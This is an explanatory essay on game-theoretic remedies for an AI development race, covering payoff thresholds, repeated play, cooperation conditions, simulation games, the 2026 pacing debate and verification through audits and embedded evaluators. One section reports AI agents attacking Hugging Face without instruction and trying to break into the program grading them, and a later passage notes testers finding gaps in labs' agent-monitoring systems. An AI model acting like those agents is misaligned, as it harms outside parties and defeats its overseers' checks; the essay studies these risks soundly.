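# Interventions that could turn an AI development race into a solvable coordination problem

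## How changing payoffs can end a race

In an AI development race, companies build more capable AI systems faster than they would choose to if their rivals went slower. Some leaders of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, say openly that they would prefer a slower pace. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this episode in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and identify the obstacle to slowing down: each firm may reason that if it does so, a rival will press ahead.

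Proposals for ending an AI race include inspections, joint pledges, deposits, new laws and treaties. If they work, they do so by changing what a developer gains or loses from its choice, or what it can expect its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to calculate how large the change has to be.

### Two developers, four outcomes

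Suppose two developers, A and B, can each choose restraint or racing. Restraint means slowing, pausing or limiting development or release so that safety work can keep up. Racing means developing as fast as possible whatever the other does. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a developer, counting all gains and losses, including revenue, reputation and the danger of disaster. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first. The numbers are only illustrative.

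| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

If B restrains, A gets 6 for restraining and 8 for racing. If B races, A gets 0 for restraining and 3 for racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 3, although each would get 6 if both restrained.

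Mutual racing is also the game's only equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If one developer alone switches to restraint, its payoff falls from 3 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, because a developer that alone switches to racing raises its payoff from 6 to 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment on one in early 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), and Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing.

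Better information about the rival does not help here, since A needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is best. More trust does not help either. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat restraint as rational when its expected value, given the probability p that the other side cooperates, exceeds the expected value of defecting. In the example, A would need 6p to exceed 8p + 3(1 − p), which requires p > 3. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will restrain.

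*Against racing to AGI* (2025), which disputes that racing is dominant, sets out a similar matrix and warns against putting much weight on anything beyond the order of the payoffs. That is sound advice for identifying which game the developers are in, but the size of a remedy also depends on the gaps between the payoffs.

The order in which players rank the outcomes is also an assumption. In a single round of the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player gets 2 if both play unsafe and only 1 if both play safe. Game theorists call this ordering Deadlock, and it gives the players nothing to coordinate on because both prefer mutual unsafe play. The dilemma appears only because risk accumulates over the whole race and a player can lose everything. Two players who always play safe expect a total of 59 each, while two who always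 play unsafe expect 68 each multiplied by the probability of avoiding that loss. Mutual safe play therefore has the higher expected payoff once the risk of loss exceeds about 13%.

### What it means to solve the game

Askell and colleagues describe solving such a problem as turning it into one where mutual cooperation is rational. This could mean that restraint becomes the dominant strategy, so each developer holds back without needing to trust anyone. It could also mean that mutual restraint becomes one of two equilibria, so each developer holds back if it expects the other to and races otherwise.

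A third meaning of "solved" in political argument is that somebody outside the game enforces restraint. A government that can physically halt a training run removes the bottom row of the table, so A's preference for 8 over 6 no longer matters. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) traces this idea to Hobbes, who thought people should collectively hire an authority to set rules and punishments. The developers cannot create such an authority just by choosing better strategies within the game. Noncooperative game theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* defines it, deals with agents who lack external mechanisms for enforcing agreements. Enforcement therefore depends on whether an authority exists that is able and willing to act.

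An authority that cannot halt a training run can still punish the developer for racing. The effect depends on the expected penalty, which is the penalty for racing multiplied by the probability that the authority catches the racer and makes it pay. A fine of 10 that is collected from one racer in four is an expected penalty of 2.5. The expected penalty reduces both payoffs for racing and leaves the payoffs for restraint at 6 and 0, so the game changes as the penalty grows.

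| Expected penalty | Racing while the other restrains (restraint pays 6) | Racing while the other races (restraint pays 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 3 | Racing is dominant |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | Racing is dominant |
| 2.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | Two equilibria |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | Restraint is dominant |

The first threshold is 2, the difference between 8 and 6. If the expected penalty for racing is higher than this, a developer no longer gains by racing against a rival that restrains, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. The second threshold is 3, the difference between 3 and 0. Above 3, a developer no longer gains by racing even against a rival that races, so restraint is dominant. At exactly 2 or 3, a developer is indifferent between racing and restraining in the corresponding case. A penalty below 2 leaves the developers worse off than no penalty, because both still race. For example,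 an expected penalty of 1 reduces each developer's payoff from 3 to 2.

When the expected penalty F is between the thresholds of 2 and 3, the developers are in a stag hunt, also called an assurance game. The name comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can leave to catch a hare alone. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, and both developers prefer the first, but a developer that restrains while the other races still gets 0. Under Askell and colleagues' condition, A restrains only if p, the probability it assigns to B's restraint, exceeds 3 − F. That probability must be above 90% at a penalty of 2.1, 50% at 2.5, and 10% at 2.9. A penalty can therefore be large enough to make mutual restraint an equilibrium but far too small to persuade a developer that doubts the other will restrain.

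The middle band is a stag hunt because, with these numbers, a developer loses more by restraining alone (3) than it gains by racing alone (2). If those two values were reversed, a penalty between the thresholds would create a game of chicken, in which each developer wants to do the opposite of the other.

The effect of a penalty also depends on which racers it covers. Suppose it applies only to a developer that breaks a deal the other has kept. The payoff of 8 for racing while the other restrains then falls, but the payoff of 3 for mutual racing does not. Restraint never becomes dominant, however large the penalty, because racing remains the best reply to a racer. The confidence A needs that B will restrain also falls more slowly, to 3/(1 + F). With an expected penalty of 5, A must still think B more likely than not to restrain, whereas the same penalty on all racing would make restraint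 A's best choice whatever B does.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pair of cutoffs in a much richer model, where the risk of disaster replaces the fine. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant disaster rate that would give racing from the safety line the same value as it has under the actual, changing risk.

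When that hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms level with safety cannot sustain permanent pacing in the kind of equilibrium the model focuses on, where strategies depend only on the current state of play. When it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium. Between these cutoffs, permanent pacing and constant racing are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, where the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and set the hazard at 0.9. Against a rival that always races, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going, even though both firms would do better if both paced. The result describes a model, not any actual company, but it suggests that the three bands don't arise only from using a two-by-two table.

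### When the developers meet again

Developers release one model after another, and each can respond to what the other did last time. This repetition can sustain restraint without any outside penalty, because each developer can punish a rival for racing by racing in later rounds.

Take the harshest version of this threat, which game theorists call grim trigger: restrain as long as the other restrains, and after a single breach race for ever. John Nash had already described it in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment. A developer that keeps restraining gets 6 in every period. One that breaches gets 8 now and 3 in every period afterwards, so it gains 2 once and loses 3 each time after that. Let w be the weight it puts on the next period relative to the present one, with w² on the period after that, and so on. The later weights add up to w/(1 − w), and restraint holds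 when

3w/(1 − w) ≥ 2, which is the same as w ≥ (8 − 6)/(8 − 3) = 0.4.

A developer could value the next period less than half as much as the present one and still find a breach unprofitable. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. It is also harsh, since the punisher's payoff falls from 6 to 3 along with the offender's. One misread signal would end cooperation for good, which is why Askell and colleagues see strategic value in a degree of forgiveness. This result also depends on the rival noticing a breach after one period, and slower detection makes breaching more attractive.

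The weight w is the product of how much a developer values the next period relative to the present one and the probability that the contest will continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that it makes little difference to the mathematics of repeated games which of the two factors w is taken to represent. A developer that values the next period at 0.9 of the present one and is sure it will come has a weight of 0.9, well above the 0.4 threshold. If there is only a 40% chance of a next period in which the rival can still respond, the weight drops to 0.36 and restraint fails.

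A prize that ends the race reduces the weight on future payoffs, because a winner whose rival can never catch up need not fear the string of 3s that was supposed to deter it. The prize also increases the temptation to race. If it added 5 to the payoff for racing alone, making that 13, the required weight would rise from 0.4 to (13 − 6)/(13 − 3) = 0.7 while the available weight fell. Askell and colleagues noted in 2019 that very rapid progress could have a similar effect by making the race more like a game that the parties play once. They also called the case for a definite finishing line speculative and thought the race might instead be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. Whether there is a finishing line affects how much repetition can help sustain cooperation.

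A known last round undermines cooperation nearly as much as a decisive prize does. In the last round, neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both race. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to hold back in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Laboratory subjects do not carry this reasoning all the way back at first. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that players of fixed-length games come to cooperate conditionally up to some threshold round, and that the first defection moves earlier as they gain experience.

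Experiments without a fixed end are more encouraging. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó had subjects play prisoner's dilemmas that continued at random, and the prospect of further rounds significantly reduced opportunistic behaviour. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools many such experiments and reports that cooperation is more likely where it can be an equilibrium. Where it cannot, cooperation decays to low levels with experience, according to *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also by Dal Bó and Fréchette. Passing the threshold therefore looks necessary for cooperation but does not guarantee it, because racing for ever remains an equilibrium of the repeated game at any weight on the future. Repetition moves the developers from a prisoner's dilemma towards something like a stag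 hunt. The subjects were people in laboratories, and it is uncertain how far the pattern carries over to companies with billions at stake.

### The remedy depends on the starting game

In a stag hunt, each developer already wants to show restraint if the other does, but lacks a good reason to believe that the other will. A credible announcement, an inspection of the rival's laboratory, or a contract that binds nobody until both have signed can provide enough reassurance. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same reassurance is useless or worse, because a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint can race and take the payoff of 8. Solving it requires changing the payoffs or enforcing restraint. Askell and colleagues point out that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the reverse. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark built from game-theoretic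 scenarios, classifies capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. A policymaker who is unsure which game is under way therefore takes a risk by relying on reassurance alone.

The main proposals pull on different numbers in the example, and some of them work partly on confidence.

| Measure | What it moves |
|---|---|
| Verification (means of checking that others keep their promises) | Lowers the 8 and the 3 by making penalties more likely to reach a racer; raises confidence in the other side |
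| Public pledges and joint commitments | Lower the 8 by the reputational cost of a broken promise; raise confidence |
| Assurance contracts (binding only once enough parties have signed) | Reduce the risk of ending up with the 0 |
| Bonds and escrowed deposits (money put up in advance) | Lower the 8 by the forfeited sum, and the 3 as well if both sides forfeit |
| Antitrust safe harbour (legal protection for defined cooperation between competitors) | Raises the 6 by removing legal risk from a joint agreement |
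| Regulation | Lowers the 8 and the 3 for every developer under the law, or removes the option to race |
| Liability and insurance | Lower the 8 and the 3 by the damages or premiums a racer can expect to pay |
| Sharing the gains from AI | Lowers the 8 and raises the 0, because the winner gives up part of its profits |
| Treaties | Lower the 8 and the 3 for developers in several countries at once |

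## Five conditions that favour cooperation

Nearly every measure in that table changes either a payoff or one developer's belief about the other. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, sort these changes into five conditions that favour cooperation. They say a company cooperates when it keeps its investment in safety at an acceptable level, and it can still compete over everything else. The stronger each condition is, the more reason a company has to cooperate.

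| Condition | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A developer is more confident that the other will restrain | p, the probability A assigns to B's restraint, rises |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | The 6 rises |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone costs less | The 0 rises |
| Low advantage | Racing alone gains less | The 8 falls |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less | The 3 falls |

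The payoffs are those a developer expects, so a measure can work by changing the actual payoffs or by correcting mistaken beliefs about them. For example, a developer that underrates the danger of its own systems sees little risk in racing while others hold back, so its more cautious rivals have less reason to expect restraint in return. Close competition also makes cooperation harder, because it raises the value of getting ahead while a rival holds back.

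A companion post, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), gives examples from other industries. A maker of USB connectors gains little by departing from the standard, since its plugs would not fit most devices (low advantage). Electronics manufacturers had to switch to lead-free solder to sell in the European Union, so those that switched had little to lose if a rival did not (low exposure). After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry (shared downside).

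Askell and colleagues point out that the nuclear industry's institute has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the scheme and impose sanctions. The chemical industry's scheme, Responsible Care, has no such agreement and a poorer reputation. Although shared fear may have started the nuclear scheme, the threat of punishment may have kept it working.

### Four strategies

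Askell and colleagues propose four strategies for strengthening these conditions. One is to promote accurate beliefs about the opportunities for cooperation. Some people wrongly think that developers can safely ignore security risks, or that the companies' interests conflict more than they do. It also helps if shared concerns become common knowledge, so that each company knows of them and knows that the others do too.

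Another is joint work on research problems whose solutions everybody could use, such as mathematical proofs about how a system will behave, or datasets for safety research. Shared solutions make safety less expensive, which reduces both what a company loses by restraining itself alone and what it gains by neglecting safety. Working together also lets each company see what the others are doing.

They also want developers to open more of their work to outside scrutiny, for example by explaining release decisions, admitting visitors or paying people who find flaws. They advise companies to do this in stages, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating at any one of them. A more demanding version is to use embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside a developer.

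The last strategy is to reward high standards and penalise low ones. The incentives could be social (praise and criticism), economic, legal, or specific to AI, such as early access to the newest computing hardware. Askell and colleagues think that well-designed incentives could help with all five conditions at once, and they mention agreements to share the winner's gains as one possibility. They call the four strategies "robustly desirable" but concede that their account leaves many questions unanswered, including how much each strategy would achieve.

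### How much confidence is enough

The two-developer example can supply part of an answer, though its numbers are illustrative and not estimates. Let G be what A gains by restraining instead of racing when B restrains, and let L be what A loses by restraining instead of racing when B races. A does better to restrain when

pG > (1 − p)L.

In the unchanged example G is −2 and L is 3, so restraint never pays, however confident A is.

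With the expected penalty of 2.5 on all racing, G and L are both 0.5, which gives the 50% threshold calculated earlier. Suppose the payoff for restraining alone also rises from 0 to 0.3, perhaps because customers pay more for safer products. L then falls to 0.2, and the confidence A needs falls to 0.2/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 29%.

This lower threshold can itself create trust. If B knows that A needs only 29% confidence, B has more reason to expect A's restraint, and vice versa. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of feedback and warn that it also works in reverse, with one company's loss of confidence giving the next a reason to stop cooperating.

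More developers make the thresholds harder to meet. Suppose A has four rivals, needs all of them to show restraint, and thinks each will independently do so with the same probability. To be 50% confident in all four, A must be about 84% confident in each. The lower threshold of 29% still requires about 73% confidence in each. Trust can decide the outcome only when G is positive, and even then the amount required may be large.

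Askell and colleagues give the direction of each condition's effect on cooperation but not how large it is, so a policymaker who can improve only one condition gets little guidance. The inequality can be used to calculate the size of each effect, which depends on the starting game. The table below starts from the expected penalty of 2.5 and changes one payoff at a time by 0.3.

| Change | Confidence A needs |
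|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Shared upside: mutual restraint rises from 6 to 6.3 | 38% |
| Low advantage: racing alone falls from 5.5 to 5.2 | 38% |
| Low exposure: restraining alone rises from 0 to 0.3 | 29% |
| Shared downside: mutual racing falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 29% |

Without the penalty, all four changes together would leave G at 6.3 − 7.7 = −1.4, and racing would still be dominant. In a prisoner's dilemma, the gap between 8 and 6 therefore has to close, through less advantage or more shared upside, before trust and exposure begin to matter. This gives the order of priority but not how much to spend on each change, because nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers.

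The division into two choices is also a simplification, as Askell and colleagues acknowledge. Companies can invest more or less in safety, and may fall short without meaning to. They may also disagree about whether a rival has kept its word. Each of these complications makes p harder to estimate than it appears from the arithmetic.

### Simulated races

Role-play is one way to see how people behave when the conditions are weak. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a game called "Intelligence Rising", which three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play states and two play technology companies, typically from the United States and China. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among AI projects without knowing the others'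 choices. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the consequences, often with dice.

The rules give players a shared downside. The race ends with "radically transformative" AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Often, more than one team reaches it in the final turn. Each then rolls separately for the safety of its system, and if any system is unsafe, the story ends badly. Players were also unusually likely to know about this downside, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

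When research was public, a race between companies almost always developed. The companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves, particularly near the end of a game. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. In those games, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and made cheating easier or harder depending on how much effort had gone into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial research capacity cheated.

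In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team the choice to delay deploying its most advanced system. No team ever chose to delay over imminent safety concerns.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report good results in games when states coordinated, and when players paused development before reaching the most advanced systems, though they add that such caution is perhaps less realistic. At least one team championed safety in almost every game, but that did not guarantee a good ending. Good endings were most likely when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years and reached agreements with rigorous verification, though even then the outcome usually depended on a roll of the dice.

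These games offer limited evidence about how real companies would behave. The facilitators designed the game, judged its moves and wrote the paper, and they describe their own biases frankly. They completed their record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and they report recurring patterns without counting how often agreements failed. They also call the game implicitly zero-sum, which leaves little room for players to gain together. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), on an earlier version of the game, presents the method as a way to illuminate plausible futures and to educate, which is a more modest purpose than predicting how often companies will defect.

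Players may also have raced because they thought a technology company would. If so, the games show what informed people expect of companies, which still matters somewhat because developers act on their expectations of one another. But the failure to delay deserves more weight than the other results, because these players understood the danger better than most people do, had no real money at stake, and still didn't hold back when they knew they risked a common disaster.

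### Why a shared danger may restrain nobody

Even if all developers fear the same disaster, each can still have reason to race. Suppose each developer that races adds an expected loss of h to both. Racing alone then yields 8 − h, restraining alone yields −h, and mutual racing yields 3 − 2h. A does better to restrain only if h exceeds 2 when its rival restrains, or 3 when its rival races.

These thresholds are the same as those for the expected penalty because A weighs only the loss that its own racing brings on itself. At h = 1.9, both developers race and each gets −0.8, whereas mutual restraint would have given each 6. Each developer's racing does 3.8 of damage to the pair, but the developer counts only the 1.9 that falls on itself and ignores any losses to the public.

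A developer's confidence in its own safeguards weakens the deterrent further. The developer may believe that a catastrophe is likely but would come from a careless rival's system. It then assigns a large h to the rival and a small one to itself, and it races because its own restraint would not remove the danger it fears.

The danger might instead arise only if both race, for example because neither would then have time to test its systems. If the payoff for mutual racing fell from 3 to −1 and nothing else changed, the developers would be in a game of chicken. A would restrain only if it thought B less than one-third likely to restrain. Otherwise it would race and rely on B to be cautious. Greater trust makes cooperation less attractive in such a game, an exception that Askell and colleagues note. A shared downside therefore helps most when each developer believes that its own racing puts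 it in danger.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to. They also tried to break into the program grading their performance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, concedes that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

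Amodei calls it a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every frontier developer to act as if the attack had happened to it. In the example's terms, he is asking developers to revise their own h as well as their opinion of OpenAI.

Some of them seemed to agree. Altman and Musk expressed support within hours, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. It is hard to say how much of this support the attack caused. Amodei also cites the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI as a reason to slow down. Anthropic had already said in June, before the attack, that the world should have the option to slow or pause development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments,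 not companies acting alone, should set the rules. Public support is also easy to give, and a company may have other motives for giving it. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed Amodei's later proposals for legislation as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote instead in a post that every laboratory already has "the responsibility and incentive" to move at a safe pace (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He argued that users will not want agents that disobey their instructions and that companies face liability for harm (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety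 and security, without asking rivals to do the same.

If Zuckerberg is right, the example's payoffs are wrong. Lost customers and legal claims would already reduce the payoffs from racing from 8 to below 6 and from 3 to below 0, so each developer would choose restraint regardless of what the others did. The Muse delay does suggest that a company can decide on its own that some restraint is worthwhile, but it concerned the release of one product. Zuckerberg also said that Meta devotes most of its computing power to serving users rather than to self-improving AI, so Meta may be a poor guide to developers that compete over self-improving AI.

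Askell and colleagues had answered the general argument in 2019. Markets reward safety when buyers can judge it and the harm falls on them. Buyers of AI often cannot judge its safety, and much of the harm may fall on other people. Hugging Face, for example, was an outsider that somebody else's agents attacked. Liability can cover harm to outsiders, but a company cannot pay for a disaster larger than its assets.

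Amodei himself relies on part of Zuckerberg's mechanism. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff and rivals copy them. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become interested in the practice "almost without fail". He offers no figures and regards the commercial race to the bottom as "very real". By the end of November he was calling for legislation as the only way to make every developer comply.

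Developers' actions are better evidence than their statements. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to its *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November). According to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Anthropic delayed its next model's pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, by six weeks. Neither company made its delay conditional on the other's restraint.

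In the unchanged example, a developer that expects its rival to race would never do this. Each company may have valued racing less because it feared its own systems, or the delays may have been too short to weaken its position much. Both companies had also experienced trouble with their own agents. Restraint by a developer with no such trouble would be stronger evidence that developers across the industry saw a shared downside.

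The attack probably made the danger more vivid, at least to the companies whose systems had misbehaved, but it did much less for the other conditions. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. In its November statement, OpenAI complained that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Another incident might frighten every developer further, but it would not give them that information.

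## Checking that others restrain

OpenAI's complaint that it cannot tell whether other laboratories follow comparable standards is about a lack of verification, which most other measures require. A court can fine a developer for a breach only if someone detects it. An escrow holder needs grounds for keeping a deposit, and a developer that plans to race if its rivals do needs to know when they have started.

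### How often and how soon

Suppose the penalty for racing in the two-developer example is 4, which is again an illustrative number. If q is the probability that a racer is caught and penalized, the expected penalty is 4q. Mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium once 4q exceeds 2, which requires q above 50%. Restraint becomes dominant once 4q exceeds 3, which requires q above 75%. A penalty of 10 would lower those thresholds to 20% and 30%, provided that the racer can pay it and somebody is willing to collect it.

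False alarms push the thresholds back up. If inspectors wrongly penalise a restraining developer with probability f, restraint also carries an expected penalty of 4f, so q − f must exceed 50%. If inspectors catch 60% of racers but wrongly penalise 15% of restrainers, the difference is 45% and racing remains dominant.

Slow detection does its damage in repeated play. A developer that breaches a deal unnoticed for k periods gets 8 instead of 6 in each of them, and 3 in every period afterwards. With w as the weight on the next period, restraint holds only if

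wᵏ ≥ 0.4.

If the rival notices after one period, w must be at least 0.40. A delay of three periods raises that minimum to about 0.74, and a delay of six raises it to about 0.86. The developer that kept its word gets 0 during the delay.

The quantity wᵏ is the weight a developer puts on the moment when retaliation begins, so the longest detection delay at which restraint is sustainable depends on how fast the race is moving. Suppose a developer discounts the future only because somebody may win the race for good. If the chance of that is 10% a month, restraint is sustainable with a delay of up to eight months, but at 20% a month the limit falls to four.

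### What outsiders can see

| Means | What it shows | What can escape it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and data-centre monitoring | How much computing power a developer has, and perhaps how it uses it | Better algorithms, undeclared or rented chips, training disguised as ordinary service to users | Mainly a research subject |
| Audits of documents and models | Whether the evidence supports a developer's claims | Whatever the developer leaves out | Several completed, all voluntary |
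| Embedded evaluators | Training, unreleased models and internal practice | Systems and staff outside the agreed access | Employee-like access for one team at Anthropic, narrower pilots at OpenAI |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever employees know | Secrets that few people share or that staff are afraid to report | Possible anywhere, but dependent on protection |

A model's release is the easiest thing to check because it is public, but it is a poor guide to restraint, since a developer can stop releasing models and keep building them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, saw evidence of such unreleased work when it examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models since July, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had stated in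 a public document that its models' progress had recently accelerated to 1.7 times the earlier rate. METR's figure was 1.9, and METR attributed the difference to the newer models it included (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

The chips used to train AI models fill large buildings and draw a lot of electricity, so an outsider can estimate a developer's total computing capacity without its permission. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because the same hardware can train a new model or serve customers. A developer could also rent capacity elsewhere or split a training run between sites. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) lists verification mechanisms among the research areas best suited to cooperation between rival states. That is politically encouraging, but it also implies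 that verification still needs research.

The more serious objection to relying on compute is that a developer could respect a limit on compute growth and still speed up, as METR's study shows. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, though it called that number very uncertain. Anyone tracking only the growth of Anthropic's training compute would have seen no sign that progress had nearly doubled in speed. The study doesn't show that a cap on compute would fail to slow a developer, because METR measured what had changed, not what Anthropic could have done with fewer chips.

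An agreement on pace would therefore have to cover the use of AI to build AI, the hardest of these to measure. METR used benchmark scores, compute records and interviews. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive, because they answered with little effort and individual gains can differ from the company's overall gain. METR estimated overall that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If Anthropic had promised to stay below 1.5 times the old rate, nobody could have said with confidence whether it had kept the promise.

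Vague wording makes this worse, because even good evidence settles little if the two sides can read the rule differently. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. The blogger thezvi quotes her comment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic said it would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

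Checking an individual training run requires access to its records: the data, the intermediate versions of the model, and logs of what the model did. These records can show whether a model misbehaves and how it learned to. But an evaluator with full access to one run may not know about another that the developer has not mentioned. Compute monitoring could help here, even though it does not detect better algorithms, because chips that no declared run accounts for would be a reason to ask questions.

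### What audits have caught

An audit tests a developer's claims against evidence the public cannot see. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key staff. The arrangement relies on the developer's honesty, since the developer supplies nearly all the evidence.

It has still produced unwelcome findings. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR criticised the sample size and question framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had partly relied on. It later compared the public and private versions of the August report with other internal data and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration under way (KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown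 calls, research group says*). Both findings corrected what outsiders would otherwise have believed, though neither showed that a developer had broken a promise.

Audits can also cover several rivals at once, which matters more for a race than examining one company closely. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk report published in May. Access to several competitors therefore seems achievable, at least for a voluntary exercise with no penalty.

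Auditors depend on the developers' own records, which may be incomplete. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in which outside testers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. An agent that evaded this monitoring might leave no trace for an auditor to find, even if everyone at the company were honest.

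### Who has been let inside

Embedded evaluators have employee-like access, which is meant to reduce this dependence on what a developer chooses to hand over. In September, Amodei made them the first step of his pacing plan and called them the key to verifying any commitment to slow down. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the step unilaterally, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

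Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this access (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reproduces many of the terms.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems | No approval needed; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
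| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The August risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Accenture's AI business Faculty, at Anthropic | Model evaluations and adversarial testing, at an early stage | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
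| METR, at OpenAI | Model versions and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Reports to come |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected alignment tests for six weeks from early December | Editorial control, subject to redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

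METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei described. It excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, gave similar categories as grounds for redaction, which would let METR see the material but not publish it. Whether METR can see the architecture matters for checking the pace of development, because a better architecture can make a model stronger without more compute.

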